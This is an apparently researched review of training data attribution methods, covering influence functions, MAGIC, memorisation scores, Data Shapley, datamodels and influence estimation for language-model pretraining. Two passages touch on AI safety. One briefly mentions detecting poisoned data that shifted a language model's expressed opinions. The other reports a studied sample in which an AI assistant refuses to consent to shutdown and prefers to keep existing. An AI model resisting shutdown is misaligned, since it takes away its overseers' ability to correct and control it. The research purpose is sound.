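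In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) give another reason why an average may not be enough. Suppose that removing one example always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. The average gain is the same, but a developer who will retrain only once should remove the first example, because its gain is certain. A developer who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

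One way to define an example's influence is by how easily a statistical test could tell whether it was in the training data. Such a test can raise a false alarm or miss a real difference, and a curve shows the trade-off between these errors. For training that consists of many small, similar steps, this curve provably approaches the one for telling apart two normal distributions with the same spread. The influence can then be described by the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. If removing an example changes a result by 0.01 on average, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.1, this distance is 0.1. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the removal in only about 6% of runs.

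This number measures how detectable an effect is, so the same average effect gives a smaller number when training is noisier. Panda and colleagues estimate it from a single training run by comparing gradients from batches that include the example with gradients from batches that don't. They report that they used this method to find poisoned examples that shifted the opinions expressed by the language model Llama-3.1-8B. However, successive steps of one run are not independent, and they all follow from the same starting parameters, so a single run can't show directly how the example's effect would vary with different starting parameters.

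### Differentiating through training

Unrolled differentiation needs no retraining to estimate the effect of a removal. It gives the example slightly less weight throughout training and calculates how the parameters respond at each step. Let *r* be the rate at which the parameters change as the example loses weight, *η* the step size, *H* the Hessian of the training loss and *g* the gradient of the loss on the example. When each step uses all the data, the rule is

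new *r* = (1 − *ηH*) × old *r* + *ηg*

The first term carries forward the effect of earlier steps, and the second adds the effect of the current step. When training uses random batches, *H* is computed from the current batch, and the second term appears only if that batch contains the example. With *n* training examples, the estimated effect of removing the example is *r*/*n*.

The mean of 2, 4 and 12 shows how this works. Suppose training starts from a prediction of 0 with a step size of 0.25. The loss is the squared error, so *H* is 2 and each step takes the prediction halfway to 6. For the removal of the 12, the estimates are:

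| Steps | Prediction | Estimated change if the 12 is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | −2.00 |
| 2 | 4.50 | −2.50 |
| 3 | 5.25 | −2.50 |
| 4 | 5.63 | −2.38 |
| 10 | 5.99 | −2.02 |

The estimates approach −2, which is also what an influence function gives for the finished model. Both methods differ from the true change of −3 because they extrapolate from a small change in weight.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that the two methods also converge for many models whose loss isn't convex. Bae and colleagues had matched influence functions to the proximal Bregman response function, which starts from a finished model, whereas this theorem connects them to the whole training run. It applies to runs that end at a local minimum, under these conditions:

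- The example's gradient and the Hessian stay bounded and change smoothly as the parameters move.
- The step sizes shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum has no limit.
- The parameters and their sensitivity *r* stay bounded during training.
- At a minimum, the example's gradient has no component in directions where the training loss is flat.
- The curvatures at the minima are either zero or safely above zero.
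- Near a minimum, training without random batches would converge fast enough.

Even then, *r* may include an extra part along the flat directions, which an influence function can't predict. In the experiment with concrete, this part barely changed the output, and late in training the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 0.9.

The theorem makes influence functions easier to justify for neural networks, but its third condition excludes the hardest cases, where sensitivity keeps growing exponentially. Schioppa and colleagues' experiments suggest this can happen. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that either method predicts the effect of removing an example completely. In the two-parameter model, training would eventually take *b* to 1 even if the second example had only a millionth of its full weight, so the sensitivity at full weight falls to zero as training continues.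 Only removing the example completely leaves *b* at 0, and the derivative at full weight doesn't reflect that jump.

### Asking about one particular model

People often want to know about a model that already exists, not the average over possible training runs. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) splits the error in any prediction about retraining into the gap between the prediction and the average result, which a better method can reduce, and the variation between runs, which no method can predict from the data alone. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, even a perfect prediction of the average would typically be off by about 0.1 for a single run.

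They remove the second part by fixing all the randomness, including the starting parameters and the order of the data. The result of training then depends only on the weights of the training examples, and they ask how this particular run would have ended without some of those examples.

Their method, MAGIC, computes the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to every example's weight. It works backward through the training steps from the finished model. At each step it computes how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the query's loss, then how that loss depended on the parameters before the step. Adding up these contributions gives the influence of every training example on one query. The rule for *r* instead follows one example forward through training and can give its influence on many queries.

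Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data, retrained with the same randomness, and compared MAGIC's predicted losses with the actual ones. For an image network trained on CIFAR-10, the average Spearman correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC predicted the size of the changes as well as their order. Its accuracy fell when they removed more of the data, up to 20%, because the straight-line extrapolation then had to cover a larger change.

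These results show that much of the earlier disagreement came from inexact derivatives and randomness, and that the effects of small removals can be highly predictable. The comparison favours MAGIC, though, because the other methods don't use the particular run's random choices. And because the test removed examples in groups, it doesn't directly show how accurate a single example's score is.

The method has two practical limits. Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, which was about 15 minutes on one processor for the CIFAR-10 network but would be far more for a large language model. Training must also be *smooth*, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect, and many standard training procedures are not. One remedy is to start the analysis from a model already trained for a few hundred steps, but the scores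 then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps.

Fixing the randomness is the natural choice when a dispute is about what one released model learned from a book. But part of the measured effect may be an accident of that run, and a different seed could give the opposite sign. A publisher who wants to know whether the book generally helps such models needs the average effect across seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom note that repeating the calculation with several seeds gives this average.

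### The linear datamodeling score

The test of MAGIC used the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), a common measure, as did Wang and colleagues' test on random halves of the data. To compute it, a researcher trains models on many random subsets of the training data and records each model's output on a query. For each subset, the attribution method predicts the output, usually by adding up the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over queries. Outside MAGIC's setting, the actual output for each subset should be averaged over models trained with different seeds.

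If the effects of 50,000 examples simply added up, the outputs of models trained on random halves would vary about 112 times as much as the results of single removals, making them easier to distinguish from the noise. But the LDS is computed from sums over thousands of examples, in which errors in individual scores can cancel out. A high LDS is therefore good evidence about groups of examples but weaker evidence about any one of them.

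Even this measure suffers from seed noise. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compared the variance between seeds on the same subset with the variance between subsets once seed noise is averaged out. If the ratio of the first to the second is *λ* and the researcher averages *R* seeds per subset, the measured correlation is

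measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + *λ*/*R*)

This formula is for the ordinary correlation, which they found to be within about 0.02 of the Spearman version. Setting the true correlation to 1 gives the highest score that a perfect method could get:

| Model and data | Noise-to-signal ratio | Highest score, one seed | Highest score, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
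| BERT, QNLI (matching questions to answers) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The ratios are medians over queries. A score of 0.4 with one seed would be close to the maximum on CIFAR-10 but far below it on QNLI. Scores are not directly comparable across datasets or across studies that used different numbers of seeds.

Vary and colleagues show that training with only two seeds per subset is enough to estimate the variance between seeds and subtract it. This correction let them reproduce the usual five-seed score just as accurately with two to five times fewer training runs.

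### When a model influences its own training data

Every method so far assumes that removing an example would leave the rest of the training data unchanged. This is not true of a system that learns from the results of its own actions, such as a recommender that learns from clicks on the items it showed. Removing one example changes the model, and the changed model then collects different data. The same happens in some later stages of language-model training, where the model learns from responses it generated.

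In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege (2026) distinguishes two ways to define an example's influence in this setting. The first replays the recorded data, so the learner sees the same later examples but never learns from the removed one. The second lets the changed learner act again and collect new data, then averages over the possible outcomes. When the data don't depend on the learner, the two definitions agree on average.

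Suppose a diner has an unusually bad meal at a good restaurant, tries a different restaurant the next day, and finds it even better. In the replay, the diner skips the lesson of the bad meal but still visits the second restaurant, because that visit is in the record. The bad meal then looks harmful, since its only effect was to give the diner a wrong opinion of the first restaurant. But without it, the diner would probably have gone back to the first restaurant and never discovered the better one, so the bad meal was helpful. Rege proves that the two definitions can give opposite signs even for a learner that chooses between two options only twice.

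Rege shows that even replaying every possible sequence of later data and knowing each one's original probability is not enough in general to work out the second kind of influence, because this doesn't show how those probabilities would change if the learner were different. The calculation becomes possible if the learner affects future data only through its choice of actions and the researcher knows the probability of each choice. The researcher can then give more weight to recorded sequences that the changed learner would have been more likely to produce, provided the original learner had some chance of producing them.

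These results are theoretical, and Rege doesn't measure the gap in language-model training. For the two-option learner, the gap shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as the learner keeps a reasonable chance of choosing either option. Replay is therefore a good approximation when each example changes the learner only slightly.

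## Memorised examples and redundant examples

Removing an example has the largest effect when nothing else in the data can replace it. If a training set contains only one photograph of a rare breed of dog, a classifier may label that photograph correctly only because it was trained on that photograph. Removing one of a thousand photographs of a common breed changes almost nothing, even though the classifier may have learned to recognise the breed entirely from those photographs.

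### Memorisation as self-influence

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use self-influence to define how strongly a training procedure memorises an example's label:

memorisation score = (chance of a correct answer on the example after training with it) − (chance of a correct answer on it after training without it)

Both chances are calculated over the random choices made in training. The score is the expected self-influence for a loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If models label a photograph correctly in 95% of training runs that include it and 10% of those that leave it out, its score is 0.85. If the figures are 95% and 94%, its score is only 0.01, because the other examples are enough to predict the label. A model can therefore fit an example perfectly without memorising it in this sense.

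Measuring these scores directly for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data, so each model serves as a run with the examples in its training set and a run without the rest. They trained 4,000 models for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 for ImageNet. Each CIFAR-100 image was in about 2,800 of the training sets and missing from about 1,200, enough to estimate its score to within about 0.02. The same models can be used to estimate the influence of every training image on every test image.

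On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, 36% of the images (18,099 of 50,000) had scores of at least 0.25. Images with scores near 0 were typical members of their class, while those near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. Memorisation was much rarer on MNIST, where the digits vary less and each class has thousands of examples.

Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut that was 720 times faster. They trained one network on all the CIFAR-100 images, kept its features fixed, and retrained only the final layer on the random subsets. With this method, only 38 images scored above 0.25, because the earlier layers had already learned from the images that were left out when the final layer was retrained. Koh and Liang's clownfish case has the same limitation.

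### The long-tail account

Successful networks memorise the labels of mislabelled photographs, even though this seems useless. In 2019 Feldman proposed an explanation based on the *long tail* of rare cases in natural data. A class such as "dog" contains many subgroups, most of them rare, and a training set may include only one example of a given subgroup. A model has to memorise that example to do well on new examples like it. But a lone example of a rare subgroup looks much like a labelling error, so a procedure that memorises the useful examples will memorise the errors too.

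Suppose there are 1,000 rare kinds of picture, each making up one picture in 10,000, and the training set has 10,000 pictures. About 368 of the kinds will appear exactly once. If a model ignores every example that is the only one of its kind, it gets new pictures of those kinds wrong, which lowers its accuracy by about 3.7 percentage points. Memorising a mislabelled picture reduces accuracy only slightly by comparison if few new pictures resemble it.

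This account predicts that many memorised training images should each help with one or two particular test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs with the same label in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of a correct answer on the test image by at least 0.15:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
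| Different test images in the pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images paired with only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

The pairs are fairly reproducible. When Feldman and Zhang repeated the CIFAR-100 search with two separate sets of 2,000 models, about 82% of the pairs found with each set were also found with the other.

Feldman and Zhang then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 of the 50,000, and trained 100 new models. Average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 matched test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. The removed images therefore helped almost only with the test images that the scores had linked them to. This is some of the best evidence that influence scores can identify what a model's answers depend on, because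 retraining confirmed the links.

Some of these pairs reflect how people collected the data. When the influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of those showed similar subjects in unrelated photographs, as the long-tail account predicts.

Removing all the ImageNet images with scores of 0.3 or more lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. Memorised images therefore contributed slightly more to accuracy than average. The comparison can't show how much of that contribution came from memorisation, because removing an image also removes what the network learned from it about features it shares with other images.

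### Suppressing memorisation without removing data

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by leaving the training set intact. They gave each training image a second, random label and added an output layer to predict it from the network's features. Because the random labels follow no pattern, the layer can succeed only if the features carry information about individual images. In a network trained on ImageNet, it predicted about 70% of the labels correctly, with 100,000 possible labels.

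Becker and colleagues then penalised the network whenever this layer succeeded. The penalty raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100. They suggest that the penalty's effect depends on how well the training set covers each kind of image. A network that can't memorise has to learn what the examples have in common, and if there are too few examples, it learns accidental similarities.

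Further experiments support this explanation. The benefit disappeared for networks trained on smaller portions of ImageNet, even though these networks memorised more of their training data. When some of the data had wrong labels added, suppressing memorisation helped considerably. On a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few images, suppressing memorisation left the network unable to recognise those classes.

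These results limit the long-tail account but don't refute it. Memorisation seems to help with rare cases and to hurt when the data are noisy or already plentiful. But the penalty did not remove memorisation on ImageNet. It was applied to the last layer of features, and information about individual images increased in several earlier layers. When Becker and colleagues penalised every layer, test accuracy did not improve.

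A memorised example may also help with queries that look quite different from it. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to add up the values of three handwritten characters. Some characters appeared only once in the training data. Networks that processed each character separately could still handle new inputs containing two of these rare characters, provided they had memorised the training data. Networks did much worse if strong weight decay prevented memorisation or if they processed all three characters as one input.

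An answer of this kind depends on two memorised examples, just as the answer about the bridge designer's birthplace depended on two passages. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs with the same label, so their search could miss such examples when the training input and the query have different sums.

### Two copies, either of which is enough

Suppose a model's training data include two copies of the same example, and the model answers a query correctly if at least one copy is present and wrongly if neither is. Let the loss be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. As with the two passages that gave the year the bridge opened, removing either copy alone leaves the loss at 0, so each has a LOO influence of 0, but removing both raises the loss to 1.

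The score of 0 shows that the model didn't need A, but the model may still have used it. Both copies changed the parameters during training, and since they are identical, there is no reason to say that the model learned the answer from only one of them. The duplicated point in the regression had a small influence for the same reason.

Training on random subsets reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. If each model sees a random 70% of the data, B is missing from 30% of the training sets, so A gets a score of 0.3. With three copies, the other two are both missing from only 9% of the training sets, so each copy gets a score of 0.09. Feldman and Zhang's threshold of 0.25 would exclude all three copies, even if the model could not answer without at least one of them.

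Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured this effect in a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Their data consisted of 1,000 unique questions with answers and another 100 questions that each appeared five times. One of the five answers was the original, and each of the others had one token (a word or part of a word) replaced at random. They trained 1,000 models on random halves of the data, then measured each record's self-influence and how closely a model reproduced the answer when given the question:

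| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Average self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Similarity of the generated answer to the original (0 to 1) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of the unique records, but the models reproduced their answers about five times as closely. Using self-influence to find text that a model might reveal would therefore miss the records most at risk. The last row suggests that comparing the influence of the top few training examples would be a better check. The most influential example for a unique record was usually the record itself, by a wide margin, while several examples had similar influence for a record with near-duplicates.

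The same check worked on ordinary data. Meeus and colleagues found a CIFAR-10 image with a self-influence of 0.6680 and another training image whose influence on it was 0.6681. The two were near-duplicates. The earlier *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) also found that, among about 38,000 texts with near-duplicates in a dataset of two million, texts with more near-duplicates tended to have lower memorisation scores, with a correlation of −0.39.

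### Data Shapley

One can also divide the credit for a result among all the examples, instead of measuring what would happen without one of them. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, do this with the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for sharing a reward among people who earned it together. They imagine adding the training examples one at a time in a random order and retraining the model after each addition. An example's Shapley value is the improvement from adding it, averaged over all possible orders.

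If A comes before B, adding A changes the answer from wrong to right and adding B changes nothing. If B comes first, their effects are swapped. Each therefore has a Shapley value of 1/2, and the two values add up to the joint effect of 1.

The same quantity can be written as a sum over subsets. Let *V*(*S*) be the performance of a model trained on the subset *S*, and let *n* be the number of examples. Then

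Shapley value of *i* = (1/*n*) Σ [*V*(*S* with *i* added) − *V*(*S*)] / *N*(*S*)

The sum runs over every subset *S* of the other *n* − 1 examples, and *N*(*S*) is the number of those subsets that have the same size as *S*. Every subset size gets the same total weight, so an example's contribution to training sets of five examples counts as much as its contribution to nearly complete ones. LOO influence uses only the complete set.

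The scores for several copies of an example, any one of which is enough for a correct answer, show how the methods differ:

| Number of copies | LOO influence | Random 70% subsets | Random 50% subsets | Shapley value | Effect of removing all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 1 |

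Only the Shapley values of the copies always add up to the effect of removing them all.

Ghorbani and Zou justify the Shapley value with three conditions for fairness. An example that never changes performance should get zero, two examples that always make the same contribution should get equal values, and an example's values for separate performance measures should add up to its value for their sum. LOO scores satisfy all three conditions as stated, although Ghorbani and Zou say they violate them. The two copies, for instance, get equal scores, although both are zero. LOO scores lack a further property from Shapley's original theory, that the shares add up to the whole reward. This property matters for paying people for their data, one of Ghorbani and Zou's aims, but an explanation of a prediction doesn't necessarily need it.

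A Shapley value also can't show whether an example was replaceable. If A and B are different examples and the model needs both to answer correctly, whichever is added second gets the credit, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2, just as when they are copies. LOO influence distinguishes the two cases, because each example scores 1 when both are needed and 0 when they are copies.

Calculating Shapley values exactly would require training on every subset. Ghorbani and Zou sampled random orders of the examples and stopped retraining once performance was close to that of the model trained on all the data, treating the remaining contributions as zero. They used the values to find mislabelled examples in three datasets, each with a different kind of model. Checking the lowest-valued examples first found the errors soonest in all three. LOO scores worked reasonably well for logistic regression but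 were about as good as random checking for the other two models.

The results also depend on how one measures performance. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) points out that an analyst must choose how to score models trained on very few examples, and that rescaling the performance measure can change the values. LOO rankings are less sensitive to these choices because they don't involve small training sets, and because rescaling that keeps models in the same order can't change which single removal lowers performance most.

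### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, treat the connection between training data and a prediction as a regression problem of its own. For a chosen query, each data point in this regression is an entire training run. The inputs are a list of ones and zeros that shows which training examples the run included, and the target is the resulting model's output on the query. The fitted equation is

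predicted output = *w₀* + the sum of *wᵢ* over the training examples included

The weight *wᵢ* estimates how much including example *i* raises the output on average. For an image classifier, the output is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so a negative output means a wrong answer. A penalty sets most of the weights to zero, on the assumption that a prediction depends on relatively few examples.

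The two copies show what such a regression can and can't capture. Let the output be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let the runs include neither copy, only A, only B or both, equally often. The best-fitting weights are 0.5 for each copy, with *w₀* = 0.25:

| Copies included | Actual output | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |
| One | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |

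Removing both copies lowers the regression's predicted output by 1, which is the true joint effect. But removing only one lowers it by 0.5, when the true effect is zero. The regression gives redundant examples useful scores by averaging over cases where they are and aren't needed, and this averaging makes it less accurate about removing a single example from the full data.

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, taking about 17 seconds per network. They used the same networks to fit a separate regression for each test image. Averaging over so many runs reduces the noise from chance differences in training. On new random halves, the regressions' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual outputs, each averaged over 100 networks.

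Removing a deliberately chosen group of images is a harder test because the regression was not fitted on such training sets. Ilyas and colleagues removed groups of 10 to 1,280 images, chosen in several ways, and retrained. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was still 0.96. The simple sum works well for many groups in this dataset, despite its errors when an example appears twice.

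They also used the regressions to search for the smallest group of training images whose removal would make networks misclassify a given test image. Removing 200 to 250 of the 50,000 training images was enough for about half of the test images, and removing fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth of the test images. Retraining confirmed the misclassification for over 90% of the 300 test images they checked. These sizes are upper limits, since a smaller group might have worked.

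LOO influence could easily have missed this dependence, because removing one image may have little effect when similar images remain. The best of the other methods tested, which included influence functions and feature similarity, needed over 600 removals to flip the predictions for a fifth of the test images.

### Removing groups

Influence functions can also estimate the effect of removing a group of examples, without hundreds of thousands of training runs. The usual method adds up the individual estimates, so it can't capture interactions within the group, as *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) notes. If the group is two copies of an example that the model fits perfectly, the estimated effect of removing both is zero.

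On real data the sum can be more useful than this case suggests. Koh, Ang and colleagues tested it in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), using logistic regressions on five datasets, including the hospital records, Enron emails and MNIST digits from Koh and Liang's work. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. Some groups were random. Others contained examples with similar features or gradients, or examples that all strongly influenced the same query, which should make the estimate less accurate.

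The estimates ranked the groups well, with Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but they usually understated the size of the effects, mainly because they use the Hessian of the full data. Removing a large group also removes its share of the curvature, so the parameters move further than estimated. For groups that raised the loss on the query, the estimated fall in loss from removing them was not consistently too small.

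Koh and colleagues compared this with a *Newton step*, which recalculates the Hessian without the group. For least squares, the Newton step gives the exact change in the parameters, as Cook's formula does for one point. It was accurate on most of their datasets, but it requires a new Hessian for every group.

They also showed that the high correlations are not guaranteed. If each group consists of copies of one point, the estimate always understates the effect of removing a group on a linear prediction. The size of the understatement can differ between groups, so the estimates can rank the groups in the wrong order. In their experiments, the correlations were higher when the penalty on large weights was stronger. The study covers only models whose training loss has a single minimum, so it doesn't show that group estimates are reliable for neural networks.

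Knowing the ranking can be enough to answer practical questions about groups. Koh and colleagues applied the estimates to a dataset in which automatic rules had labelled sentences about chemicals and diseases. Rules that labelled more sentences had more influence, but more accurate rules did not. In another dataset, written by paid workers, a worker's influence was unrelated to the number of examples they had contributed.

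Finding the most influential group is harder than scoring a given group. Suppose an analyst can remove two examples from a training set that contains A, its copy B, and another example, C, whose removal lowers performance by 0.1. Removing A and B would have the largest effect, lowering performance by 1. But C has the highest LOO score, so an analyst who chose by LOO score would remove C and one of the copies, lowering performance by only 0.1. Recalculating the scores after removing C wouldn't help, because A and B would still score zero. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists missed group effects among the theoretical weaknesses of LOO influence, citing *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024), a paper on this search problem.

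Redundancy causes a different problem for someone choosing which examples to keep. Patel, Karimireddy and colleagues, in *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (2026), consider a model that labels each query by its nearest training example. Suppose the data contain eleven groups of ten identical examples, and one example from a group is enough to answer all the queries near that group. One group is worth 1 and the other ten are worth 0.99 each. The ten examples with the highest Shapley values all come from the most valuable group, so together they are worth only 1, whereas one example from that group and one from each of nine others would be worth 9.91.

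Patel and colleagues prove that choosing by LOO scores can fail just as badly. In cases like this, it is better to add one example at a time and recalculate the benefit of each remaining example after every addition, because once one copy of an example has been chosen, the other copies add nothing. When the benefit of adding an example never grows as the dataset gets larger, and no example does harm, this procedure achieves at least 63% of the best possible value. The guarantee does not hold when examples are useful only in combination. Patel and colleagues therefore recommend removing duplicates first, then making sure the remaining data cover the range of likely queries, and only then choosing examples by their scores.

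## Language-model pretraining: what the influential texts contain

Language models acquire much of their knowledge during *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. These collections contain too many texts to test the removal of each one. The experiment on GPT-2 small took 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of removing 50 sequences, and C4, a widely used collection of web text, has 365 million passages.

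Researchers therefore estimate influence without retraining. On small models, they can check the estimates by removing every text of a certain kind at once, retraining, and seeing whether the removed texts had high estimated influence.

### Estimating influence at this scale

Even estimating influence takes a lot of computation, because it requires the gradient of the loss on every text. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, note that ranking all the pretraining data for one query takes about as much computation as pretraining itself. Saving the gradients would avoid recomputing them for later queries, but a single gradient of a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB, according to *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026).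 The gradients for all of C4 would take up almost 6 billion GB.

Researchers can save computation by scoring only a random sample of the texts. They can also compute gradients only for texts that share distinctive words with the query, as appliedAI describes in a plain-language summary, but this can miss texts that are related to the query only in meaning. Since the gradient of a training text is the same for every query, researchers can also score many queries in one pass through the data.

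The influence formula multiplies the query's gradient, the inverse Hessian and the training text's gradient. Three common approximations differ mainly in how they treat the Hessian. *Gradient similarity* leaves it out and compares the directions of the two gradients.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar. This method divides each parameter's gradient by its typical size, so that a few parameters with large gradients don't dominate, and then compresses the whole gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection. It replaces the Hessian with a matrix that records how the compressed gradients vary together. Part of this matrix comes from the queries, which reduces the weight of gradient components due to wording they all share, such as "X is located in the following country". The compressed gradients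 for all of C4 take up 87 TB.

*K-FAC* approximates the Hessian one layer at a time. The gradient for a layer's weights is a product of the layer's input and the loss gradient at its output. K-FAC treats these two as independent, which gives

Hessian of the layer ≈ *A* ⊗ *S*

Here *A* records how the inputs vary together, *S* does the same for the output gradients, and ⊗ multiplies each entry of *A* by the whole of *S*. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has a trillion entries, while *A* and *S* have a million each. EKFAC, the shortcut that Wang and colleagues used as their starting point, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but corrects the eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along those directions, by measuring them again from actual gradients. In a small check by Sindlinger and colleagues, this correction hardly changed the rankings.

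TrackStar also rescales all gradients to the same length, so its scores, like relative influence, can rank texts but don't estimate the effect of removing them. Without the rescaling, Chang and colleagues often got long, irrelevant passages at the top of their rankings.

### Shared words and shared themes

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to large language models, using EKFAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of words with the query but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had grown used to "existing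 under their own authority".

For the largest model, the top texts shared few words with the query but had a related theme. The most influential was a science fiction passage in which a ship's computer called Hal asks why the crew has to leave. Another was about a man lost in the desert who expects to die.

Grosse and colleagues also found that influence was spread over many texts, which suggests that typical answers do not come from memorising a few of them. But influence fell almost to zero when a text had the key phrases in the opposite order from the query. For example, a text that names a capital before its country would have little influence on a query that names the country first.

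These observations show which texts the estimate ranks highly, but not whether the model would have answered differently without them. The shutdown reply came from a fine-tuned assistant, while Grosse and colleagues computed influence only for the pretrained model it was built from. They searched only a fraction of the data and used only some of each model's layers in the calculation. They checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response function, which describes small changes to a finished model. They did not test how well that function reflects what happens in pretraining.

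### Removing a grammatical feature or a fact

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether highly ranked texts contain what a model needed to learn. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical features, they removed every sentence their filters found it in and trained a second model on the rest. They selected queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since these answers appeared to depend on the removed sentences. Finally, they scored five million sentences from the full data and counted how many of the top ten for each query had the feature.

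Each query was a pair of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and a model was right if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. They ranked the training sentences by the difference between two scores:

influence contrast = (influence on the correct sentence) − (influence on the incorrect sentence)

The subtraction should cancel the influence of text that merely resembles both sentences. The results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens were:

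| Correct and incorrect sentence | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy after removal | Top ten with the feature: gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 98% | 91% | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86% | 54% | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 59% | 45% | 37% | 15% | 50% |
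| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75% | 50% | 12% | 20% | 30% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so removal eliminated most or all of the ability for three of the features. The exception was sentences beginning with "There are", for which the second model still got 91% right. The high score of 86% therefore comes from only 69 of the 1,000 pairs.

The selection of queries was also somewhat noisy. For reflexives (words such as "himself"), 354 answers changed from right to wrong after removal, but 103 changed from wrong to right. The two models saw their data in different orders, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one of each, so some of the 354 changes were probably due to chance.

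They compared the scores with BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Like any plain similarity search, it doesn't use the model. For reflexives, every sentence in BM25's top ten had the feature, compared with 30% for K-FAC. BM25 did about as well as K-FAC on the "Which girls" questions and worse on the other two features.

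Most of the other sentences in K-FAC's top ten were still related to the feature. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. For "not … anymore", some of the related sentences had only the negation. For reflexives, related sentences made up more of the top ten as the training data grew. This fits Grosse and colleagues' finding that larger models draw on less literal matches, although Sindlinger and colleagues increased the data and the model size together.

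Influence scores would probably do worse in ordinary use, where nobody has a matching incorrect sentence to subtract. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked almost as well for "There are" and "Which girls", but much worse for reflexives and "anymore".

The scores did worse at *fact tracing*, which is finding the training texts that state a fact. Sindlinger and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about relations such as a person's place of birth. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first for all three wordings of the question. To remove a fact, they deleted every sentence that named both of its parts, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also deleted sentences that named only one part, unless that name appeared in at least 30,000 sentences.

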